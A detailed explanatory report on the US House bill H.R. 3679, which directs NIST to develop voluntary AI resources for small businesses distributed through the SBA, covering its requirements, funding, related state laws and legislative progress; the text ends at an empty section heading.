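# The Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act: the US House bill directing NIST to help small firms use AI

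## What is the bill, and which agencies does it involve?

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (H.R. 3679) on 23 February 2026. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to give small firms resources explaining what artificial intelligence (AI) is, which uses suit a small firm, and how to bring it into the business. Firms would not have to use AI or follow anything NIST published. The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. As of December 2026, that referral is the last action on record.

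Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025; Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, is a cosponsor. In a one-page summary, *H.R. 3679, the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*, the House Science Committee argues that small businesses often lack the capacity to develop or use AI on their own, especially in rural and underserved areas, which puts them at a disadvantage against larger companies. The bill would provide them with information, but no grants, loans, tax credits or software. NIST would write the material, or pick out good material that already exists, and would work with a second agency, the Small Business Administration (SBA), to get it to firms.

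### NIST and voluntary standards

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Congress set it up in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its original work was calibration and reference materials, which let different laboratories and factories trust that their measurements are comparable. It took its present name in 1988, when its mandate grew to include developing technology and transferring it to industry, according to *NIST*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

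NIST issues guidance because Congress has given it no general power to regulate industry, and a US agency can make binding rules only as far as a statute allows. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an unapproved drug off the market, but NIST has no comparable power over companies that sell or use AI software. It can run research, publish methods and recommendations, and sit on the committees that write technical standards. Its role within government is also advisory. As Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* explains, a 1995 law tasks NIST with coordinating the government's work on technical standards with the private sector's, but NIST has no control over what other federal agencies do in this field.

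A voluntary standard is a published specification or procedure that anyone may choose to follow. Firms usually adopt one because it is useful, for example because it makes parts from different makers fit together or gives customers some assurance about how a supplier works. It can become binding if a law, regulation or contract requires compliance. H.R. 3679 imposes no such requirement, and one of its clauses provides that use of the resources "shall be considered voluntary". NIST's main AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is also voluntary.

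Firms have a reason to find out about a regulator's rules, since ignoring them is expensive, but a firm that never hears of a NIST guide faces no penalty and may not know that it has missed anything. The bill's effect therefore depends a good deal on getting the guides to small firms, which the SBA would help with.

### The SBA and its resource partners

The SBA is the federal agency that supports small firms. It helps them borrow, raise investment capital and win federal contracts, and offers management advice and training. It delivers most of the advice through other organisations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, the SBA partners with third parties that train business owners online and at physical centres.

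These third parties are the SBA's "resource partners", and the bill names them as the channel for NIST's material. There are four main networks, with sizes as the SBA gives them on its own pages:

| Network | Size | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Development Centers | 63 lead centres, more than 800 service locations | Individual advice on finance, marketing, production, technology and other matters, for existing firms and people planning one |
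| SCORE | Over 9,000 volunteers in almost 200 chapters | Free mentoring by experienced business people, plus workshops and online courses |
| Women's Business Centers | More than 100 centres | Free or low-cost counselling and training, with a focus on women who own or want to start a firm |
| Veterans Business Outreach Centers | 31 organisations | Workshops, counselling and mentoring for veterans, service members and military spouses |

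The advisers are mostly not federal employees. SCORE is a nonprofit, and the SBA supports the Small Business Development Centers and Women's Business Centers with grants that the centres must match with other money. The bill directs the head of NIST to coordinate with the head of the SBA on distributing the resources through these partners. It places no duty on the partners and sets aside no money for them, so counsellors would decide whether to use the resources with their clients.

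The networks may also have less spare capacity than their size suggests. The House Small Business Committee Democrats' *National Small Business Week 2026* (2026) reports that the SBA left unpaid $10 million owed to SCORE and nearly $14 million owed to Women's Business Centers for services in fiscal year 2025, and that SCORE mentoring sessions fell 20% as a result. It also reports that the SBA's district and regional offices shrank from 640 to 470 employees in the first nine months of 2025. The document is a set of talking points against the administration, so its account of the causes is not neutral. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, the bill would add AI to the work of a system already struggling to deliver its usual services.

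### What counts as a small business

The bill is for "small business concerns", a legal term from section 3 of the Small Business Act. According to the SBA's *Small Business Size Standards* (2026), that section defines a small business concern as one that is independently owned and operated and "not dominant in its field of operation". This definition is too general to classify firms on its own, so the Act also lets the SBA set numerical limits and requires them to vary by industry to the extent that the industries differ.

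The SBA measures most manufacturers by number of employees and most other firms by annual receipts. It counts affiliates, including foreign ones, so a large company cannot qualify as small by splitting itself up. It averages a manufacturer's headcount over 24 months and a service firm's receipts over at least five years, so that one unusual year does not determine the firm's status.

The resulting limits are often much higher than the word "small" suggests. According to *SBA Proposes Significant Expansion of Small Business Size Standards* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, an engineering firm qualifies with receipts of up to $25.5 million a year, and a company doing research and development in the physical, engineering or life sciences qualifies with up to 1,000 employees. Federal Publications Seminars' *SBA Proposes the Most Sweeping Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards* lists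 a ceiling of 1,500 employees for aircraft manufacturers.

The definition is untidy because a single cut-off doesn't suit every industry. A plant with 500 workers may be very small for an aircraft maker but very large for a bakery. When the SBA began in 1953, it used a flat limit of 500 employees for manufacturers, inherited from a wartime agency that steered government contracts to small factories. Congress already doubted single cut-offs. A House committee wrote that year that it was "utterly impossible to define small business rigidly" by headcount, capital or turnover.

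The SBA's size limits for small businesses may soon rise substantially. In August 2026 it proposed raising them to 2,800 employees for research firms and aircraft manufacturers and to $252 million in receipts for engineering firms, while lowering none. The SBA estimates that about 114,541 more firms would count as small, according to Mayer Brown's *SBA Proposes Major Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards for Federal Contracts* (2026). It extended the comment period to 20 November, according to SmallGovCon's *Comment Period on Proposed Size Standards and Methodology Extended* (2026), and the current limits stay in force until it issues final rules. H.R. 3679 uses the SBA's definition of a small business, so any change would apply to the bill without Congress amending it.

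The exact size limit matters less for this bill than for contracts or loans, which are scarce, so the SBA has to decide who may have them. Any number of firms can use a published guide, and H.R. 3679 includes no procedure for checking the size of a reader's firm. The definition sets the audience for NIST's resources. That audience is hard to write for because the same resources have to serve both an aircraft-parts maker with 1,400 staff, which may well have its own software engineers, and someone who repairs bicycles alone.

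Most of the bill's audience is much closer to the bicycle repairer. In support of the bill, the House Science Committee says that the United States has 34,752,434 small businesses, which make up 99.9% of all businesses and employ 45.9% of American workers, or about 59 million people. These figures match the July 2024 edition of *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2024), a fact sheet from the Office of Advocacy, the SBA's research and advocacy arm. The fact sheet also reports, though the committee does not, that 28,477,518 of those businesses, or 81.9%, have no employees. The other 6.3 million therefore account for all 59 million jobs, an average of about nine workers each.

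These numbers use a different definition of a small business from the bill's. For research purposes, the Office of Advocacy generally treats any independent business with fewer than 500 employees as small, whatever its industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). An aircraft manufacturer with 1,400 workers is therefore small under the bill but large in these statistics. The difference hardly affects the count of firms, because the fact sheet lists only 19,688 large businesses nationwide, but it could shift the employment share somewhat.

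Second, "American workers" is too broad. If 59 million people are 45.9% of the workforce being counted, that workforce is about 129 million, which is roughly the number of private-sector employees and well below the total number of workers. The newer edition, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business 2026* (2026), correctly gives the figure as a share of private-sector workers. It keeps the percentage at 45.9% and raises the other figures to 36,207,130 small businesses and 62.3 million employees.

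By the committee's count, there is roughly one SCORE volunteer for every 3,900 small businesses, or one for every 700 that have employees. Personal advice can reach only a small part of the bill's audience in any year, so most firms would have to come across NIST's material in some other way.

### From House bill to law, and from law to money

After a member introduces a bill in the House, it goes to the committee that covers its subject, which for H.R. 3679 was Science, Space, and Technology. If the committee approves the bill, the full House can vote on it. The Senate must then pass it too, normally after review by one of its own committees. If the Senate changes the wording, both chambers must agree on one text before the bill goes to the President. The President can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Congress Docket's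 tracking page, *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*, divides this process into seven steps and places H.R. 3679 at the fifth, in the Senate. If a bill has not completed the process when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses, and its supporters must start again in the next one.

The House passed H.R. 3679 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that it often uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2022), the Speaker decides which bills may use it, usually on the advice of committee leaders who have found agreement between the parties. Debate lasts at most 40 minutes. Members cannot offer amendments on the floor, although the member who makes the motion can include changes in it beforehand. A single vote both suspends the rules and passes the bill, and it requires two-thirds of the members present and voting,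 rather than the simple majority an ordinary bill needs. If a bill falls short, the House can take it up again under its regular procedure.

Passage by this route is good evidence that few members objected, but much weaker evidence that the House examined whether the bill would work, because 40 minutes of debate without amendments leaves little room for that. It also does not bind the Senate, which sets its own timetable.

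The bill would not provide any money even if the President signed it, because Congress authorises programmes and funds them separately. An authorising law creates or changes a programme, while an appropriation lets the agency spend money from the Treasury. The House Appropriations Committee's *The Appropriations Committee* calls this a two-step process and traces it to the Constitution, which forbids drawing money from the Treasury except under "Appropriations made by Law". The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* confirms that an authorisation does not by itself provide funding.

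H.R. 3679 is only an authorising bill and specifies no amount of funding. NIST's duty to produce the resources is "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress could set aside money for this task in the annual spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, or NIST could pay for it out of its general funds, leaving less for its other activities. Either way, the work would need support from several spending laws in a row, because Congress decides on spending every year, while the bill has NIST review the resources at least every two years and report back after four.

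## What would the bill require NIST to do?

H.R. 3679 consists of a title and one amendment to section 22A of the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. 278h-1), the part of NIST's founding statute that deals with AI. The amendment would add a subsection (h), whose six paragraphs cover NIST's duty to supply resources, the requirements those resources must meet, a schedule for reviewing them, the arrangement with the SBA, the voluntary status of the resources and a report to Congress.

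### What section 22A already tells NIST to do

Section 22A, which Congress added in January 2021, requires NIST to advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI. NIST must also support work on reducing the risks of AI systems, on technical standards for "trustworthy" systems, and on ways to test training data and applications for bias. The section gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary risk management framework, which became the AI Risk Management Framework, and one year to produce guidance on data sharing and on documenting the datasets used to train AI. It also requires NIST to take part in writing AI standards.

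The section also lists things NIST's Director "may" do, such as supporting measurement research and producing datasets. In 2022 Congress added testbeds to the list, which are controlled environments for finding out how AI systems fail.

Section 22A does not mention small firms. Most of it concerns the trustworthiness of AI systems, which is mainly the job of the people who build and test them. The new subsection would add the aim of helping ordinary businesses understand and start using AI.

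NIST would supply the resources as part of its existing mission, "in carrying out subsection (a)", which sets out that mission. The bill creates no new office or programme. The House Science Committee likewise describes the bill as directing NIST to consider small firms' "unique needs" in its existing work.

### What NIST must do, and what it may choose

Under paragraph (1) of the text that the U.S. House of Representatives passed, the Director "shall" develop or identify resources for small businesses and disseminate them, if Congress provides the money. In US statutes, "shall" normally creates a duty. The resources "may include" technical standards, best practices, benchmarks, methodologies, procedures or processes. Because "may" normally leaves a choice, NIST could publish a checklist and worked examples, produce no benchmarks, and still comply. The list also doesn't look exhaustive, so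 a short video would probably count.

The bill's official long title and the committee's summary mention only developing resources, but the operative text says "develop or identify". NIST could therefore comply by pointing to existing material, without writing anything new for small firms. That material could come from NIST itself, another agency or perhaps a university or trade association. Using it would be cheaper and quicker than starting from nothing, and would avoid adding another guide to those that owners already lack time to read.

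How much NIST could rely on existing guides depends on how it reads paragraph (2), which sets six requirements for the resources. If every document had to meet all six, very few existing guides would qualify, because hardly any would contain both case studies from several industries and references to each federal programme the bill names. If only the collection as a whole had to meet them, NIST could combine a general introduction from one source with case studies from another.

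The second reading seems more natural, because a library is more likely than a leaflet to include a range of case studies. But the text is ambiguous, and NIST's own reading would probably prevail because it is hard to see who could sue the agency over a poorly chosen guide.

### The six requirements

Requirement (A) is that the resources be "generally applicable and usable by a wide range" of small businesses. Because those businesses vary so much, this pushes NIST towards general advice, which can easily be too vague to act on. Requirement (C) partly corrects for this by requiring case studies of practical uses of AI across a range of business sizes and types, so that readers can find a firm somewhat like their own.

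Under requirement (B), the resources must promote basic understanding of AI and the "identification, and adoption of proper use cases". A use case is a specific task for which a firm might use AI, such as sorting invoices. The bill does not define "proper", but a sensible reading would be that the tool saves the firm time or money and doesn't endanger customers or staff. On that reading, NIST could advise against some uses, but a guide consisting only of warnings would not satisfy the requirement, because NIST must also promote adoption.

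One of the two parts of requirement (D) is that the resources must be technology-neutral, meaning that they do not favour a particular product, vendor or technical method. Section 22A already bars the AI Risk Management Framework from prescribing specific products or services. The new rule looks stricter, because a guide that recommends a product without prescribing it could still fail to be neutral.

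The resources must also be relevant to technologies that are "accessible and suitable for small businesses". Advice on training their own language models, for example, would not help most small businesses. The committee's summary describes resources that firms can implement with readily accessible technology, but the bill requires only that the resources be relevant to such technology.

Under requirement (E), NIST must base the resources on international voluntary standards "as applicable" and keep them consistent with the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, which made federal laboratories responsible for transferring technology to industry and to state and local governments. Using international standards should help small suppliers whose larger customers, at home or abroad, already follow them. "As applicable" gives NIST some flexibility where no international standard covers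 a small firm's question.

Under requirement (F), NIST would also have to include recommendations and references to existing federal educational resources. These must cover at least the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's privacy and cybersecurity risk management frameworks, and the activities of a national cybersecurity awareness and education programme that Congress set up in 2014. The list in paragraph (1), by contrast, gives only what NIST "may include".

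### Testing a guide for a twelve-person accounting firm

To illustrate the requirements, suppose NIST drafts a 15-page guide for small accounting firms. The guide explains how a language model produces text and why that text can sound confident but be wrong. It suggests using AI to read figures off receipts and draft routine letters to clients, with an accountant checking the output each time. It warns against pasting clients' tax records into a free chatbot. Its one case study describes a twelve-person firm that cut its time on receipts from ten hours a week to four. The guide recommends one commercial product by name and ends with a link to the AI Risk Management Framework.

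| Requirement | Does the draft meet it? | What NIST could change |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Usable by a wide range of firms | Not by itself, since it is written for accountants | Move the general advice into a common guide and keep the accounting pages as a supplement |
| (B) Basic understanding and proper use cases | Yes. It explains the technology, suggests suitable tasks and names a use to avoid | Nothing |
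| (C) Case studies across sizes and types | No. It has one firm in one industry | Add, for example, a self-employed bookkeeper, a restaurant and a machine shop with 80 workers |
| (D) Technology-neutral, with accessible technology | Half. The tools are within the firm's reach, but the guide recommends a named product | Describe the features and contract terms to look for |
| (E) Based on international standards as applicable | Unclear, because it cites none | Check the advice against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and use it where it fits |
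| (F) References to federal resources | No. It links to only one of those the bill names | Add the privacy and cybersecurity frameworks and the education programme, and recommend where to start |

Most of these faults are easy to repair. The product recommendation is harder, because it may well be the part the owner most wants. Someone running a firm of twelve people has little time to compare subscriptions, and a neutral guide cannot recommend one. It can list questions for vendors, such as whether they keep clients' documents or use them to train models. These questions stay useful for longer than a recommendation and are fair to competing vendors, but the owner still has to compare the products. A counsellor at one of the SBA's resource partners might be able to help with that, since requirement (D) applies to NIST's resources and not to a counsellor's advice to a client.

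Requirement (F) could make the guide worse if NIST handled it badly, because four sets of federal material are a lot of reading for a firm with no compliance staff. But the bill requires only "recommendations and references", so a paragraph naming the few pages to read first would be enough. For this firm, those pages would probably be about security. An AI tool that reads receipts and tax documents will often send them to another company's servers, and a leak of clients' financial records could do more damage than a badly drafted letter.

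### Distribution, reviews and the report to Congress

The bill does not require NIST or anyone else to hold a training course, although the heading of paragraph (4), which covers distribution through the SBA's resource partners, refers to "training resources".

The bill counts its deadlines from the day it becomes law. Suppose the President signed it on 15 December 2026. NIST would then have to meet these dates:

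- By 15 December 2028, NIST must review the resources and update them as the Director considers appropriate.
- Within two years of that review, NIST must review them again, and so on every two years with no end date. If it finished the first review early, in June 2028, the next would be due by June 2030.
- By 15 December 2030, NIST must send Congress its one report.

The bill sets no separate deadline for the first resources. Paragraph (3) requires a review within two years, which presumably means that some resources must exist by then, but NIST could publish its first guide in November 2028 and review it a month later. Congress could have set a date, as it did in section 22A, which gave NIST one year for the data-sharing guidance and two for the risk management framework.

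The two-year review cycle is also slow for advice about AI, though NIST may review the resources more often. Neutral advice on what to ask a vendor should age fairly well, but a description of what AI tools can and cannot do could be badly out of date long before the next review is due. The bill requires only a review, so the text stays the same if the Director considers that no update is appropriate.

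The report would go to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Under paragraph (6), it must list the resources and their updates, cover their "use", include "relevant feedback" from the people who received or distributed them, and recommend further action. NIST could probably meet the "use" requirement with download counts and comments from counsellors. The bill does not require NIST to find out whether firms that read the guides went on to use AI, or whether they did better than firms that had never seen them.

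### No sum of money, and no grants

The bill does not specify a funding amount. Section 22A already authorises $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising by 10% a year to $93.7 million for fiscal year 2025. The total, about $391 million, covers everything in the section. H.R. 3679 would relabel this list of amounts from subsection (h) to (i) to make room for the new text, but would not add a year or change a figure.

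The last year on the list ended on 30 September 2025, so the new task would join a section that currently has no authorised amount. Congress could still fund it, as it often does with programmes whose authorisations have run out. But H.R. 3679 would give the people who write the spending bills no figure for what the work should cost.

The condition "subject to the availability of appropriations" applies only to the duty to supply resources, in paragraph (1). The duties to review and to report have no such condition. Read literally, the bill would require NIST to report to Congress after four years even if it had received no funding and produced nothing. The drafters probably didn't intend this.

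The bill contains no grant programme, though some online summaries say it offers grants. The WeVote Project's page on H.R. 3679, for example, says the bill "provides grants, technical support, and training" to help small businesses adopt AI. The closest thing in the text is a power that NIST already has under section 22A to use contracts, grants and cooperative agreements for its own work. NIST might use this power to pay a university to write case studies, but it would not pay for an accounting firm's software.

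### What the committee changed

The bill that the committee reported on 20 February 2026 is almost the same as the one Collins introduced in June 2025. The committee replaced all the text after the enacting clause, but the only change in substance was a phrase added to requirement (F).

The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives required references to the AI Risk Management Framework and the national cybersecurity education programme. The version reported to the House added the "privacy and cybersecurity risk management frameworks established by the Institute", and the House passed that wording unchanged.

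This is a modest improvement. Many of the risks a small firm faces when it starts using AI are ordinary privacy and security problems, such as an employee uploading a client's file to a service the firm has never vetted. Under the introduced version, NIST could have left out the documents that address these problems most directly. The phrase contains no titles or edition numbers, so it should also cover later editions of both frameworks.

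The committee made no other changes. It did not add a deadline for the first resources, an authorised funding amount or a requirement to measure results.

### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

Under paragraph (5), using the resources is voluntary, but the paragraph does not restrict how other laws may treat them. Some states have given firms that follow NIST frameworks a defence in court, and Ohio, Texas and Colorado have each approached this differently. If the new resources brought the same protection, owners would have a much better reason to read them.

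#### Ohio

Ohio offers the clearest defence, but only for data breaches. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* can give a business an affirmative defence against tort claims (civil claims for harm rather than for breach of contract) that poor security led to a breach of personal information. This defeats the claim if the business proves it. To qualify, the business must maintain and follow a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the state's list.

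The closed list in Ohio's statute includes NIST's cybersecurity framework, certain other NIST security publications, and standards from a few other bodies. Firms subject to certain federal laws on health or financial data can qualify by conforming to those laws instead. The list does not include the AI Risk Management Framework or any general category such as "other NIST guidance". New small-business AI resources would therefore almost certainly not qualify unless Ohio's legislature added them. This is an inference from the statute, since no court could have ruled on resources that do not exist.

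The resources might still help indirectly. The phrase that the committee added would require them to refer readers to NIST's cybersecurity framework, which is on Ohio's list. Under Ohio's statute, what counts as an adequate programme depends partly on a firm's size, its resources and the cost of security tools, so the accounting firm would not need defences as extensive as a bank's. It would need a written programme, and would have a year to update it whenever NIST revises the framework.

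Proving all this could be difficult. The law firm Vorys points out in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that NIST's frameworks have no standard certification process, so a firm cannot simply show the court a certificate.

#### Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a legal defence that concerns AI itself. The defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, which supplements the AI Risk Management Framework for systems that produce text, images and similar content. It also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI systems.

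The statute protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review process and also substantially complies with a recognised framework. A firm that followed NIST's profile closely but learned of the problem from the attorney general might not be covered by this provision. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarises the provision more broadly, as if substantial compliance alone were enough to avoid liability.

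New NIST resources for small firms are more likely to qualify in Texas than in Ohio, because the Texas list is open to other frameworks. A court would have to decide whether they amount to a "risk management framework" and whether that framework is nationally recognised. Publication by NIST would help with recognition. A collection of use cases and case studies is not a framework for managing risk, but a simplified edition of the AI Risk Management Framework for small firms would be much more likely to qualify. The bill would allow NIST to write one but does not require it. These conclusions are also inferences.

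The defence may not help a typical small firm much anyway, because most of the Texas prohibitions cover deliberate wrongdoing. Among other things, they forbid developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime. An accounting firm that uses AI to read receipts is very unlikely to break them. A small medical practice has more reason to pay attention, since it must tell patients when it uses AI in their care. The attorney general must also give any firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Firms that don't fix it face penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that cannot be cured.

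#### Colorado

Colorado used to give NIST's work the most weight, but no longer does. The state's 2024 AI law required businesses that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care. They could demonstrate this with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). LexBlog explains that the framework could also help a business establish an affirmative defence.

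Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), critics had called the old law too complex and burdensome, and the AI company xAI had sued to block it. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not mention NIST. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reports in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that the new act removes the affirmative defences, but considers this less significant than it appears. The act also removes the duty of reasonable care, so firms have less to defend themselves against.

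A set of specific tasks replaced that duty. Suppose the accounting firm is in Denver and uses software that ranks job applicants, and the ranking affects whom it hires. The firm must tell applicants about the software beforehand. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can ask the firm to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision. The firm must also keep records for three years. The act's definition of a covered business has no size threshold.

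A good NIST guide could help the firm prepare for this, but we can safely infer that following the guide would earn the firm no legal credit, because the act contains no defence based on any framework.

The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. In August, the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules to implement the act. An October interim draft keeps the January date, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind the attorney general later and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

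#### Courts and contracts

NIST's resources could also carry legal weight even if no state statute names them. In negligence cases, courts sometimes treat voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful business would do, and paragraph (5) does not clearly rule this out for guides published under the bill. A firm that had followed NIST's advice could cite it in its defence, and a plaintiff could cite it against a firm that had ignored a clear warning, for example about putting clients' records into a free chatbot. Insurers and large customers could also write the guides into their contracts.

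## How did the bill pass the House, and where does it stand now?

### The first attempt in 2024

Collins and Stevens first introduced the bill in the previous Congress, on 30 July 2024, as H.R. 9197, with the same title and basic plan. On 11 September the House Science Committee approved it along with eight other AI bills. In the committee's announcement, its chairman at the time, Frank Lucas, said the bills would advance AI "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations".

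The committee approved H.R. 9197 by voice vote after very little debate. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told members that the parties had already agreed on every bill and amendment, and asked them to keep their statements short. Collins made the same argument about small firms' disadvantage that the committee later used for H.R. 3679. Stevens wanted NIST to copy its own cybersecurity programme for small firms, which offers guidance on recognising and reducing risks.

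The committee made one change, proposed by Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat. It added the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST programme whose regional partners train and advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. Collins and Stevens left the partnership out when they reintroduced the bill in 2025, and the text that the House passed doesn't mention it. Nobody in the House debate explained why. The omission may matter, because NIST runs this network itself but would have to go through the SBA to reach the SBA's resource partners. H.R. 3679 allows NIST to send its guides to the manufacturing centres but doesn't instruct it to.

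Three organisations endorsed H.R. 9197:

- The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy think tank, said that the bill fitted its mission of widening access to AI as "a catalyst for economic development". One of its AI policy specialists added that small businesses should feel able to use AI safely.
- The Software & Information Industry Association, whose nearly 400 members include AI developers, wrote to the committee in support of eight of the nine bills. SIIA (2024) gave H.R. 9197 one sentence, on the important role of small businesses in AI.
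- The App Association (2024), which represents small software companies, wrote a week after the committee vote that the bill would help small businesses with the particular challenges they face in competing and innovating.

These endorsements show goodwill but little else. None of the three endorsers explained how a NIST guide would change what a firm does. Two represent companies that sell software and stand to gain if more small firms buy it. The App Association's members are small businesses, but they build apps, so their needs are probably very different from those of a restaurant or a plumber.

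Another of the nine bills would have set up a federal centre for AI reliability, and SIIA warned that Congress needed to follow the authorisation with enough money for the centre to do its work. The warning applies equally to H.R. 9197, but SIIA didn't repeat it there, perhaps because the bill seemed too small to need it.

The full House never voted on H.R. 9197. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

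### From committee to the House floor

Collins introduced H.R. 3679 on 3 June 2025. Eight days later the Science Committee approved it 35 to 0, the only vote on either version with a recorded count.

The bill then waited for more than eight months. The committee filed its written report on Friday, 20 February 2026, and the House passed the bill the following Monday. The U.S. House of Representatives' list of actions includes no reason for the delay. The delay need not reflect doubts about the bill, since House leaders often schedule uncontroversial bills in batches. The House passed two other Science Committee bills that day, one on aircraft that fight wildfires and one on commercial satellite data, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairman Babin, Ranking Member Lofgren Applaud House Passage* (2026). By then three more Democrats, Laura Gillen, Eugene Vindman and Josh Gottheimer,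 had signed on as sponsors.

Members seem to have debated the bill for about ten of the 40 minutes that suspension of the rules allows. In the official Congressional Record (2026), the 4:20 p.m. time mark appears during the opening speech, and the 4:30 p.m. mark appears after members had moved on to the next bill.

### Why there is no list of who voted for it

The House passed H.R. 3679 by voice vote. In a voice vote, members in favour call out "aye", those against call out "no", and the presiding officer judges which side has won. This bill needed the support of two-thirds of those voting. The clerk records no names or totals. Any member can then demand a recorded vote ("the yeas and nays"), which the House must hold if one-fifth of the members present support the demand.

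Nobody asked for a recorded vote on H.R. 3679. William Timmons of South Carolina asked for one on the next bill, about the quality of information that agencies use in making rules, and the House postponed that vote. Timmons had just urged colleagues to pass the bill. A demand for a recorded vote is therefore not a reliable sign of opposition, since supporters may want a large majority on record.

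H.R. 3679 is quite unlikely to have had substantial opposition in the House. The committee vote was 35–0, and opponents could easily have forced a recorded vote on the floor but did not. The lack of a recorded vote doesn't prove that the whole House was in favour, since many members were probably absent and some may have disliked the bill but not enough to come to the floor.

### What supporters argued on the floor

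Three members spoke, all in favor of the bill: Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chairs the Science Committee; Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat; and Collins.

They mainly argued that small firms are falling behind large ones. Babin said major companies were investing heavily in AI, while many small businesses could not yet make full use of it because doing so takes "significant expertise and capital". Collins said small firms often lack the know-how or the money. Subramanyam said they don't have "the millions of dollars and the teams of consultants" that AI requires.

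All three speakers described a shortage of money as well as knowledge, but the bill offers only knowledge. This may be less of a problem than their speeches imply. A large custom system might cost millions of dollars, but a small firm can subscribe to an existing AI tool for far less. Its main difficulty may well be knowing which tool to buy and what to use it for, and a good guide could help with that.

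None of the speakers said how many small firms use AI, how far behind they are, or what NIST's work would cost. Collins said that small businesses account for nearly 43% of US economic output and 46% of the workforce, but these figures don't show that small firms lag in using AI.

Babin also presented the bill as a way for small businesses to help the country compete with "the Chinese Communist Party across every dimension of the AI race". Presumably he meant that the US economy would grow faster if millions of small firms got more done with AI. That could happen, but only if the guides change what a very large number of firms do, and Babin gave no reason to expect this. He also said that the bill "will eliminate roadblocks" to using AI, which greatly overstates what voluntary guides can do.

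Subramanyam made the most specific case for giving the job to NIST. He said that AI was moving from simple automation to agents, systems that act with some independence, and that these could deal with customers, handle sensitive data and make decisions. That increases the risks to privacy and cybersecurity. An owner can discard a bad letter drafted by a chatbot, but an agent with access to the firm's email may send it, with a client's tax return attached, before anyone has read it. Subramanyam said that the new work would build on NIST's Small Business Cybersecurity Corner, a collection of advice for small firms.

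The two parties emphasised different things. Babin and Collins spoke mostly about getting firms to use AI and said almost nothing about its dangers, while Subramanyam gave the risks nearly as much time as the benefits. Stevens did not speak in the debate, but her office's announcement of the result, *House Passes Rep. Stevens' Bipartisan Bill to Help Small Businesses* (2026), stresses helping firms grow "without unnecessary risk". The bill asks NIST both to promote adoption and to refer firms to guidance on risk, so members with either priority could vote for it. The bill leaves NIST to decide how much space each gets.

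### What has happened in the Senate

The Senate read the bill twice and referred it to the Commerce Committee on 24 February, according to IEDC's *U.S. House Passes Small Business AI Advancement Act* (2026). The readings are a formality and do not mean that senators discussed the bill. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB8516* (2026), a tracking page for a related bill, still listed the referral as the latest action on H.R. 3679. It showed no hearing, committee vote or floor vote.

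The bill also seems to lack a Senate companion, meaning a bill with the same or nearly the same text that a senator has introduced. A legislative tracker's entry for the House bill listed none in September 2025. A companion would give the bill a Senate sponsor with a reason to press the committee for a vote.

Two members of the Senate Commerce Committee have their own bill with a similar aim. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, reintroduced the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act in February 2026, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Training for Small Business Offered in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, S. 3888, would have the Commerce Department and the SBA develop AI toolkits for small firms.

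This could help H.R. 3679, because it shows that influential members of the relevant committee care about the subject. It could also hurt the bill's chances, because those members may prefer to advance their own bill or combine the two, and a combined bill would have to go back to the House.

### Attempts to put it in a larger bill

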